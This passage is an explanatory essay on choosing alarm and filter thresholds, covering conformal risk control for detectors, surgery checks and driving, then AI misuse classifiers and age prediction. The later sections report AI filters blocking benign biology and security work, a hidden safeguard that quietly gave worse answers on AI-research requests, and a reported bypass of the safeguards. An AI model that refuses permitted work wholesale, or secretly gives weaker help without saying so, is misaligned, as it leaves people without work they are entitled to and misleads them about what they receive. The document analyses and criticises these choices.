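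The added 1 in the formula treats the next case as a miss. This works because a new hazardous case from the same source as the 199 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all are ranked by estimated danger. The system misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which happens 5 percent of the time.

The argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so a case from the calibration set could just as well have been the new one. The other main conditions, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), are that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises when the threshold becomes more cautious. The loss can be a fraction, such as the share of pedestrians in an image that a detector misses.

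For a simple miss rate, the estimates don't have to be calibrated, because only their ranking matters. If a colleague has already multiplied every estimate by five as a safety margin, the threshold set on held-out data also rises fivefold and the system makes the same decisions, so the margin isn't counted twice. This method can't improve a poor ranking. If a model ranks many hazards below harmless cases, a threshold low enough to catch those hazards will also produce many false alarms.

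### How many hazardous cases it takes

Even if the system misses none of the calibration cases, the formula gives 1 / (n + 1), so a target of 1 percent requires n to be at least 99. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, the team will have to search about 99,000 cases to find 99 hazardous ones. Staged or simulated hazards can substitute only if they resemble the real ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the team will deploy a threshold from just one of them. With 99 cases, the threshold is the lowest score, and the probability that more than 1 percent of future hazards score below it is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent.

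A team that wants 90 percent confidence in its own threshold needs more cases. If the true miss rate were α, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to make this chance at most 10 percent.

| Target miss rate | Fewest hazardous cases, guarantee on average | Fewest hazardous cases, 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
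| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 |

These minimums allow no misses. A team that has only the minimum must set its threshold by the single hazard that looked least dangerous, so one odd case can cause many false alarms.

Some limits need the stricter kind of test because the loss does not always rise as the threshold becomes less cautious. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) limited the share of harmful items among those a text filter lets through, or of important items among those it discards. This share can fall when the filter lets through or discards more items. For example, 1 of the 10 lowest-scoring messages may be harmful (10 percent), but only 5 of the lowest 100 (5 percent).

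They compared three ways of setting the threshold for 47 combinations of model and dataset, with limits from 5 to 50 percent. The first method took the models' scores at face value as probabilities and exceeded the limit in 42 percent of the settings they could evaluate. The second tuned the threshold until it just met the limit on held-out data. It exceeded the limit in 51.7 percent, though usually by much less. A failure rate of roughly half is expected, since a threshold with no margin on one sample will fail on about half of new ones. The third method certified a threshold only if a statistical test gave 90 percent confidence that it met the limit. It exceeded the limit in 7.8 percent of cases, but at a limit of 5 percent it could certify a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

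Comparing many candidates also requires more data. If a team tests 100 unrelated policies and wants at most a 10 percent chance of certifying any bad one, it can allow each a chance of 0.1 percent. For a 5 percent miss rate, the minimum number of hazardous cases then rises from 45 to 135. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which uses a classifier to silence alarms in intensive care, reports this problem. Narrowing down the candidates on separate data beforehand increased the number of data splits in which a policy could be certified from 1 to 8 out of 15. A search along a single threshold does not need the extra data if the miss rate can only rise as the threshold does.

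### The price in false alarms

Conformal risk control fixes the miss rate and leaves the number of false alarms to the model. Some recent studies report that number.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two small, publicly available image models, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on 4,306 photographs. Each model draws boxes around suspected fire or smoke and gives each box a confidence score, and the system raises an alarm if the highest score reaches the threshold. With the same threshold of 0.5, one model missed 17.3 percent of the hazardous images and the other missed 8.4 percent.

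Sandireddy then randomly split the photographs in half 200 times, each time choosing the threshold on the hazardous images in one half and testing it on the other. The average miss rate met every target. For a 5 percent target, the typical threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s.

| Target miss rate | False alarms, YOLOv8n | False alarms, YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
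| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

The last step involves a large tradeoff because some of the missed fires were tiny or hidden in haze, and the model drew no box on them. Those images score zero, so no useful threshold can catch them.

Whether the stricter target is worth it depends on the base rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a fire. Moving YOLOv8n from a 5 percent target to a 1 percent target catches about 4 more fires and adds about 6,900 false alarms, or roughly 1,700 for each extra fire caught. A team that considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm should not make that change. Every target miss rate implies a number of false alarms the team will accept to avoid one more miss, and the team should calculate that number before adopting the target.

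In driving, the number of false detections that comes with the margin varies even more. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a limit of 20 percent on the average share of objects per image that a camera model trained on ordinary photographs could miss. On a set of bad-weather photographs, the miss rate in fog was 25.1 percent with a single threshold for all conditions. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand brought the miss rate to between 18.8 and 19.4 percent in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

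A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night, and meeting the 20 percent limit there produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Later software may discard a false detection before it causes an unnecessary stop, but a planner that had to process 117 nonexistent objects in every image could hardly drive. The limit can't go much lower at night, because the model failed to detect 11 to 18 percent of the objects at any threshold. These results suggest that the team needs a better camera or model, or should not drive in those conditions.

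Taylor and colleagues propose instead that the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The cost-ratio rule then gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + λ). In fog, however, 17 percent of the detections with an estimated probability of about 9 percent were real, so the rule would discard too many real detections. They plan to calculate the threshold both ways and use the more cautious one.

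#### Training the model for the threshold it will get

A model trained for general accuracy may be poor at separating the least obvious hazards from harmless cases, and meeting a strict miss target depends on detecting those hazards. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) therefore includes the choice of threshold in training. The method splits each small batch of training examples in half, sets the threshold on one half by conformal risk control, and measures false positives at that threshold on the other. It then adjusts the model to reduce those false positives, accounting for how the adjustment moves the threshold. After training, the method sets the final threshold on fresh calibration data, so the guarantee still holds.

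They tested this on a model that marks which pixels of a colonoscopy image belong to a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. With a target of missing 1 percent of polyp pixels, the usual method of calibrating a finished model wrongly marked as many as 80 percent of the healthy pixels. The new method cut false positives by 23 to 42 percent on average across targets of 1, 5 and 10 percent, with the same guarantee on misses, but it can only be used if the model can be retrained.

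### When the average hides the dangerous cases

At the 5 percent target, Sandireddy's two detectors missed over 8 percent of the images that showed smoke but no fire. They met the overall target because they missed fewer than 1 percent of the images that showed both. An early-warning system needs the lower miss rate on the smoke-only images, since faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) found the same problem in surgery, in a form that is harder to fix. During keyhole gallbladder removal, a surgeon who mistakes one duct for another can injure the bile duct. Guidelines therefore call for a clear view of the anatomy, known as the *critical view of safety*, before the surgeon places the first clip. The study examined an automated check that uses the surgical video to either confirm this view or prompt the surgeon to look again. Confirming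 an insufficient view counts as a miss.

Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. In 27 percent of the insufficient training videos, one of the three had judged the view sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call these videos disputed. They calibrated the check on 700 videos so that it would confirm 10 percent of insufficient views on average, fixed every setting in advance, and tested it once on 300 more. They also tested a stricter threshold that had to meet the 10 percent limit with 90 percent confidence for each of several groups, including disputed videos and videos from particular countries and equipment makers.

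| Videos in the test | Confirmed, average limit | Confirmed, limit for each group |
|---|---|---|
| All insufficient (238) | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Disputed (39) | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| Clearly insufficient (199) | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Sufficient, confirmed in time (62) | 35% | 10% |

The average rate was almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for disputed videos was twice the limit. Only 39 videos were disputed, so their true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 37 percent. In the development data, three different models also exceeded the limit on disputed videos, with rates of 17 to 21 percent.

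Disputed videos have a higher error rate because they look more like sufficient videos than other insufficient ones do, and so get higher scores. A limit on the average error rate also allows a model to improve on clear videos while getting worse on disputed ones. If disputed videos make up 27 percent of the insufficient ones and the overall rate is 10 percent, a rate of 6 percent for clear videos implies about 21 percent for disputed ones. If a better model halves the clear rate to 3 percent and the team recalibrates to the same overall limit, the disputed rate rises to 29 percent. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of how experts vote, greater accuracy never reduces the disputed rate at a fixed average limit. Their experiments pointed in the same direction but were inconclusive.

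The check is meant to catch views that a surgeon wrongly believes to be sufficient, and its stated error rate was wrong by a factor of two for the videos where that mistake is easiest to make. This matters even though a disputed view could be sufficient and the majority of a small panel may be wrong. Xiang and colleagues estimate that most experts would reject 77 percent of the disputed videos, but this depends on their statistical model, and the votes alone are consistent with anything from 38 to 100 percent. The study also does not measure injuries, because they are too rare.

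Protecting those videos reduced the share of sufficient views that the check confirmed in time from 35 to 10 percent. On the development data, requiring high confidence in the overall rate alone left this share at 33 percent, and adding the limit for disputed videos lowered it to 11 percent. Counting disputed misses 5 or 11 times as heavily in a single average was not enough, because it left their rate at 16 to 19 percent. At its strictest, the check confirms too few sufficient views to be of much use, and the remedy is a model that can tell disputed views from sufficient ones.

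#### Choosing the groups

A team can protect a group with its own threshold only if the system can recognise that group during use. A car may be able to detect darkness, so it can use a stricter threshold at night than during the day. But during an operation, nobody knows whether three experts would disagree about the video. The team can still group the calibration data by the experts' votes, but it must then apply to every patient the strictest threshold that any group requires.

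Each group also needs its own minimum number of hazardous cases. With 135 disputed training videos, Xiang and colleagues could have certified a miss-rate limit of 5 percent for that group but not 1 percent. A less strict option applies ordinary conformal risk control to each group, which limits each group's miss rate only on average over calibration sets. In the test, this option confirmed 11 of the 62 sufficient videos in time, compared with 6 for the stricter version. But when the researchers repeatedly redrew the calibration data, at least one group's miss rate exceeded the limit in 19 to 32 percent of draws, compared with under 2 percent for the stricter version.

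Sometimes nobody can identify the vulnerable group in advance. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, examined how unevenly conformal risk control spreads its errors over colonoscopy images. The target was to find 90 percent of the polyp pixels, but the share found in each image differed from that target by an average of 15.7 percentage points. They adapted the threshold to each image's scores, recalibrated the probabilities and used different settings for images with larger and smaller predicted polyps. The average difference fell to 10.1 points. Most of the improvement came from the first two changes, so better probabilities can help even where the basic guarantee does not need them.

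A team can also limit the conditional value at risk, here the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, whatever they turn out to be. That average can never be more than ten times the overall average, so keeping the overall loss below 2 percent keeps the worst tenth below 20 percent. By this crude route, the team needs at least 49 calibration images instead of the 4 required for an overall limit of 20 percent. Yeh and colleagues offer a finer method, which replaces each loss L with

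t + max(0, L − t) / 0.1

where the team fixes the level t beforehand on other data. With t = 0.1, an image in which the model misses 5 percent of a polyp counts as 0.1, and one in which it misses 30 percent counts as 2.1. The few bad images then dominate the calculation, as they should if a badly missed polyp matters more than many slightly misplaced edges.

### Certifying a finished policy

Engineers can use the same approach to decide whether to run a trained policy at all. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) developed such a test for policies that control industrial plants and tried it on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. They call a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of a specified mix of normal and difficult operating conditions.

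The system searches for the conditions under which each policy begins to fail. A separate model uses the results to estimate the probability that the policy is unsafe. To set a margin, the team compares the model's estimates for 500 other policies with their outcomes, counting only underestimates of danger as errors. It uses the 90th percentile of these errors as the margin and adds it to the new policy's estimate. If the total is at most 5 percent, the policy goes into use. If the estimate alone exceeds 5 percent, the system rejects the policy. If only the total exceeds 5 percent, the system makes no decision and a conventional controller runs the plant.

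Unsafe policies made up 4.4 percent of those this test approved, compared with 8.6 percent for a test based on an ensemble's disagreement. This test also reached a decision on more policies, 88.6 percent compared with 79.8 percent.

The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures only that at most 10 percent of *all* policies will be both approved and unsafe. If the test approved half of them, as many as 20 percent of the approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The margin can also be zero. If only 8 percent of the calibration policies were unsafe, at least 92 percent of the errors would be zero, and so would the 90th percentile. The guarantee would then hold only because unsafe policies were rare. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of the same form for an AI agent that operates a phone. If only 0.5 percent of proposed actions were harmful,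 a 1 percent limit could allow every action. A team should therefore compare any such limit with the base rate of unsafe policies or harmful actions.

#### When conditions change

Jang and colleagues also changed the operating conditions after calibration. When the new conditions differed from the specified mix by 10 percent, the share of unsafe policies among those approved rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. When they differed by 30 percent, the share reached 19.4 percent, and repeated recalibration reduced it to 9.2 percent. The driving model failed at night for the same reason: daytime images were not exchangeable with night-time ones.

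If a team can foresee the change, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, for example by counting last winter's drives more heavily than last summer's. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops this approach. But its guarantee includes an allowance for the remaining difference between old and new conditions, and Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows how large that difference is. The team therefore has to guess the weights and still has to choose part of its margin by judgement.

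### Combining several classifiers

Classifiers can vote on whether a case is hazardous, much as an ensemble of value models can supply a cautious estimate. A team can set the alarm to go off if any classifier detects a hazard, if most do, or only if all do. Suppose three classifiers each miss 20 percent of hazards and raise false alarms in 5 percent of harmless cases.

| The system raises an alarm if | Independent errors: misses / false alarms | Correlation of 0.5: misses / false alarms |
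|---|---|---|
| one chosen classifier does | 20% / 5% | 20% / 5% |
| any of the three does | 0.8% / 14.3% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| at least two do | 10.4% / 0.7% | 15.2% / 2.9% |
| all three do | 48.8% / 0.01% | 34.4% / 2.5% |

The excellent results in the first column assume independent errors, but classifiers trained on similar data tend to fail on the same cases. The correlated column assumes that all three classifiers give the same answer half the time and err independently otherwise. The any-alarm rule then misses 13 times as many hazards as it would if all errors were independent. If the three always made the same errors, every rule would perform like a single classifier. The team should therefore measure the combined system's miss rate on held-out hazards, because multiplying the separate miss rates can greatly underestimate it.

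Requiring classifiers to agree before raising a danger alarm is incautious. Requiring agreement is cautious only when they must agree that a case is *safe*, which is the same as raising the alarm if any one of them flags danger.

Combining the scores before applying a threshold keeps more information than counting votes. If three classifiers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4, only one exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so a majority vote would not flag the case, but the average of 0.58 would. As with reward models, averaging doesn't remove errors the classifiers share. Taking the highest score is more cautious, but it builds a margin into the estimate, so a team that compares it with a threshold based on how harmful each of the two errors is will add caution twice. Calibrating the threshold on the combined score avoids this.

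Calibration also allows a fair comparison of the rules. Sandireddy tried another way of combining the detector's boxes, which multiplies the probabilities that each of the three strongest boxes is wrong and subtracts the product from 1. Three boxes that each score 0.3 then give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, whereas taking the highest score gives 0.3. The formula assumes the boxes are independent evidence, so three boxes around the same cloud can add up to a false alarm. At a fixed threshold of 0.25, the formula caught more fires than the highest score did but also raised more false alarms, which is weak evidence about which rule is better. When both rules were calibrated to miss 5 percent, the formula raised fewer false alarms, at 1.9 percent against 2.3 for one model and 1.2 against 1.4 for the other.

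## Setting the threshold of filters against AI misuse

Companies that run large AI models use classifiers to screen requests and answers for serious misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said publicly which way it wants these filters to err. It calls its allowance a "safety margin", and in 2026 it announced both increases and reductions in that margin.

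Serious misuse makes up a tiny share of requests, but the filter screens an enormous volume of traffic, and a single miss could in the worst case contribute to many deaths. Some users deliberately try to get past the filter, so the harmful requests it receives in use may be harder to recognise than those in its test data. That difference would break the main assumption of conformal risk control, so a miss rate measured on held-out examples doesn't guarantee the miss rate in use.

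### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's filters. The team wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, about what content to allow and what to block. They then used a language model to generate examples of both kinds and trained classifiers on them.

The prototype filter prioritized catching misuse and refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version refused about 1.74 percent. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

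Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of the chemical-weapons filter by capping false alarms and then choosing the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks in their test data. One cap allowed false alarms on at most 5 percent of single questions from a public collection of chats. Conformal risk control caps the misses instead. Capping false alarms makes sense for a product that people must be willing to use, but the calculation leaves out the harm done by a miss, so whoever picks the caps implicitly judges how much that harm matters.

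Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newer filter in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent, but that earlier figure came from a different model, a different sample and a filter for chemical weapons alone. The new system refuses about a third less than Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073 percent.

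| Filter | Share refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 improved version | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 chemical-weapons filter | 0.38% (increase) | 3,800 |
| Older design, 2026 figure | 0.073% | 730 |
| New system, January 2026 | 0.05% | 500 |

In the new system, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations screens every request and passes about 55,000 in a million to a larger classifier. Of those, 500 end in refusal, so more than 99 percent of the small classifier's flags don't lead to a refusal. The small classifier can therefore err heavily towards caution, like any screening step.

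### Why most flags are false

Suppose 10 requests in a million are serious misuse and the filter catches 9 of them. If it refuses 500 requests per million, 491 of those refusals, or 98 percent, are mistakes. At the 2025 rate of 3,800 refusals per million, 99.8 percent would be mistakes. For half of the 500 refusals to be correct, serious misuse would have to make up at least 250 requests per million, 25 times as many as in this example.

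A filter's threshold can be right even if most of its flags are false. The filter in the example raises about 55 false alarms for each misuse it catches, which is worthwhile if a miss is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, then by the cost-ratio rule the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misuse, including one that is 99.99 percent certain to be harmless.

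The threshold can be poorly chosen even with an average of 55. Suppose that among requests like the 200 least suspicious of the 500 refused, only one in a hundred million is real misuse. Blocking them would then be a mistake even at that cost ratio. Developers therefore need to estimate how much misuse there is among the least suspicious requests they block, which is very hard for events this rare.

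### The enlarged margin on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on computer security. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter flagged a request, the request went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice.

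Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably benign. A request gets through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. Because the filters include a safety margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and sometimes plainly benign tasks, such as debugging.

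The block was broader still in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had long stopped its models from answering a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors, and the new model was better at real laboratory problems. Harmful and useful research can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

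Under the cost-ratio rule, a filter that can't tell dangerous biology requests from the rest may have to block them all. Suppose 1 biology request in 50,000 is serious misuse and every request looks the same to the filter. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block every request. A filter that could recognise questions about blood tests as harmless would let those through, even if a miss were just as bad.

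#### Who met the false alarms

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05 percent of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If each request independently had a 0.1 percent chance of triggering a filter, about 5 percent of 50-request sessions would contain at least one trigger.

In practice, the triggers were concentrated among people who worked in the blocked subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, an outside testing organisation, ran its set of ten tests, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another outside tester, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. An average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often a biologist will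 trigger the filters, just as an average miss rate was a poor guide to the disputed surgical videos.

Security researchers complained within days. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These individual reports give no error rate, but they describe the kind of false alarm the company had said to expect. Such false alarms can also do harm, because software stays vulnerable for longer if defenders lose a useful tool.

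#### The filter that users could not see

Another safeguard, which drew stronger criticism, made Fable 5 give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. In response to the criticism, the company apologised and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8.

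*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and produce very few false positives. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

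The critics were right about the hidden block, even if it affected fewer people. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, use another model or report the mistake, but someone who unknowingly receives a worse answer may act on it. One hidden false alarm can therefore do more harm than several visible ones, so a low rate of false alarms doesn't make up for hiding them.

#### Tightening before redeployment

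On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

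The company's own tests weaken the case that this tightening prevented much harm. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Blocking a request prevents little harm when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, so the threshold for blocking such requests should be higher.

Anthropic argues that the margin also serves as a buffer, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches requests that are probably harmless before reaching dangerous ones. The company counts the Amazon case as one of these minor bypasses. This is a good reason for a margin when people are actively looking for errors, since the filter's estimates will be least reliable for those users. However, it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be, and the margin would not stop a method that opened up a whole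 class of harmful requests.

### Why a weaker model justifies a lower threshold

When Fable 5's filters flag a request, most users still get an answer. This makes false alarms less harmful, so blocking makes sense at a lower threshold.

Suppose refusing a harmless request does the user 1 unit of harm, answering it with the weaker model does only 0.1 because the answer is nearly as good, and missing a case of misuse does 100,000. A filter that refuses requests should then act when the probability of misuse is above about 1 in 100,000, while a filter that falls back to the weaker model should act above about 1 in a million. The second threshold is ten times lower because a false alarm does less harm, even though the developer values safety no more than before.

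That calculation assumes that fallback prevents all of the harm, but the weaker model may also give a malicious user some help. If Opus 4.8 would enable 30 percent of the harm, fallback prevents only 70,000 units and the threshold rises to about 1 in 700,000. Fallback is therefore a good intervention only when the weaker model is much less dangerous and nearly as useful for ordinary requests.

The cost of 0.1 is also an average. A person asking about a symptom may hardly notice the difference between the models, but a virologist who needs the stronger one loses most of what it offers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* shows several other ways in which a false alarm can cost more than one slightly worse answer:

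- After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again.
- The filter also checks files, search results and other material the model reads, so users can trigger it with text they did not write.
- Software developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request simply stops.
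- Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops before any answer begins. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that the categories it charges for have the lowest false-positive rates.

Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Anthropic's best defence of the June launch is that blocked requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Compared with not releasing Fable 5 at all, a biologist whose requests went to Opus 4.8 lost little, because that was also the best alternative before the launch, and people in other fields gained a stronger model. This defence weakens once Anthropic can build a filter that recognises everyday health questions. The existing filter should then be compared with that one, and Anthropic needs a separate reason to keep blocking those questions.

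### What the August revision changed

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, answer educational questions and help clinicians. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

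An 85 percent cut in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or from a less cautious threshold. The following made-up figures for 100,000 biology requests, 20 of them dangerous, show why we can't tell which from the number of fallbacks.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Original, higher threshold | 13,500 | 15 | 5 |
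| Retrained | 13,500 | 20 | 0 |

Raising the threshold avoids 76,500 false alarms but adds 5 misses, or one extra miss for every 15,300 false alarms avoided. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 15,300 times as bad as a false alarm. Retraining avoids the same number of false alarms without adding misses, so it is an improvement however much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Anthropic says the August update made the classifier better at telling benign from dual-use queries, and that it verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. This is plausible because the classifier was retrained and many of the requests it now allows, such as questions about symptoms, were never close to dangerous. But the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change, so an outsider cannot rule out that some of the 85 percent came from accepting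 more misses.

The number of flags can also fall because the developer decides to block less. Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders do more than attackers. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. After a policy change like this, a block that used to count as correct may count as a false alarm, even if the classifier's ability to tell requests apart has not changed. Changing the policy is sometimes the right correction, and improving the classifier would not have achieved it.

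#### Evidence about both kinds of error

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives better evidence, though only for cybersecurity. The company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, yet it expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The filter caught essentially all the harmful examples in a test covering several categories. It also blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's filter, but more than Opus 5's. A better classifier would explain both the very high detection rate and the fewer false alarms, although the new policy on source code probably contributed.

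A filter with a perfect score on a limited number of examples may still miss others, and the score can't show whether a later filter is weaker on harder cases. The false-alarm figure also has a weakness, because Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive.

Most published numbers nevertheless concern false alarms: 0.05 percent of requests, under 5 percent of sessions, 85 percent fewer fallbacks. One reason is that false alarms are easier to count. If a filter refuses 500 requests in a million, the company knows that at most 500 refusals are wrong without examining any of them. The filter doesn't record its misses, so the company has to look for them among the requests it allowed. If one of the 999,500 allowed requests is dangerous, checking 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Even when the filter blocks a request, nobody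 learns what the user would have done with an answer.

#### Knowing more about the user

Reading requests more accurately may not be enough to help professionals in the blocked subjects, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. Anthropic addresses this by verifying who is asking. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of its November 9 release, says that Fable keeps its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes.

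Verifying users can lower the base rate of misuse, which lets a filter allow more questions without the developer becoming less cautious. Suppose the filter blocks any question with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misuse. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance when anyone may ask it, the filter should block it. If checking a user's employer and purpose makes misuse 100 times less likely, the chance falls to about 1 in a million, and the filter should allow the same question under the same threshold. However, independent researchers and people at small organisations may find it hard to prove who they are, and a verified account can still be stolen or misused.

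### OpenAI's default for uncertain ages

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a similar choice about a different kind of risk. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced that in January 2026 the company began using a classifier to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Accounts classified as under 18 get extra protections, including limits on sensitive content. When OpenAI set out the plan, it said that if it was not confident about someone's age, it would "take the safer route" and use the under-18 version. In a separate statement, it said that it puts safety before privacy and freedom for teenagers.

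The arithmetic for age classifiers differs from that for misuse filters because teenagers are not rare. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to people under 18, and a classifier flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of adults. It then flags 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults, so two thirds of the flags are correct. If a lower threshold raises those rates to 98 and 15 percent, 8,000 more teenagers get the protections and 90,000 more adults lose access to some content. That is about 11 adults for each extra teenager, whereas with a filter against catastrophic misuse it might be reasonable to accept many thousands of false alarms to prevent one miss.

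Like a fallback to a weaker model, the under-18 version of ChatGPT makes a false alarm less harmful than closing the account would. But the error lasts longer than a mistaken fallback, because it affects every conversation until someone corrects it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new prediction can move an account into the under-18 version even if its owner has used the adult one before. An adult can reverse this by verifying their age. When the system launched, that meant sending a selfie to an outside identity-checking company, according to Android Authority.

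TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in the teenage version and were concerned about the privacy of the process for correcting the error. These adults must either lose access or give up personal data, and OpenAI should count both harms when it sets the threshold. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because adults who lose access have a reason to object, but teenagers whom the system takes for adults have little reason to report it.

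## Allowing for how people respond to alarms

The cost-ratio rule assigns the same penalty to every false alarm, which is reasonable when a machine acts on each alarm automatically. After many false alarms, however, people may respond more slowly or stop responding, an effect known as *alarm fatigue*. When this happens, a false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next true one.

### How a lower threshold can lead to fewer responses

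Take the earlier example of 100,000 cases, 100 of them hazardous, which an estimator sorts into four groups by risk. Suppose that the alarms go to staff, and that the share of alarms they act on is

20,000 / (20,000 + number of false alarms)

With no false alarms they act on every alarm, and with 20,000 they act on half.

| Lowest estimated risk that sets off an alarm | Hazards detected | False alarms | Share of alarms acted on | Hazards acted on |
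|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60 | 940 | 96% | 57.3 |
| 0.5% | 80 | 4,920 | 80% | 64.2 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 19,905 | 50% | 47.6 |
| 0.006% | 100 | 99,900 | 17% | 16.7 |

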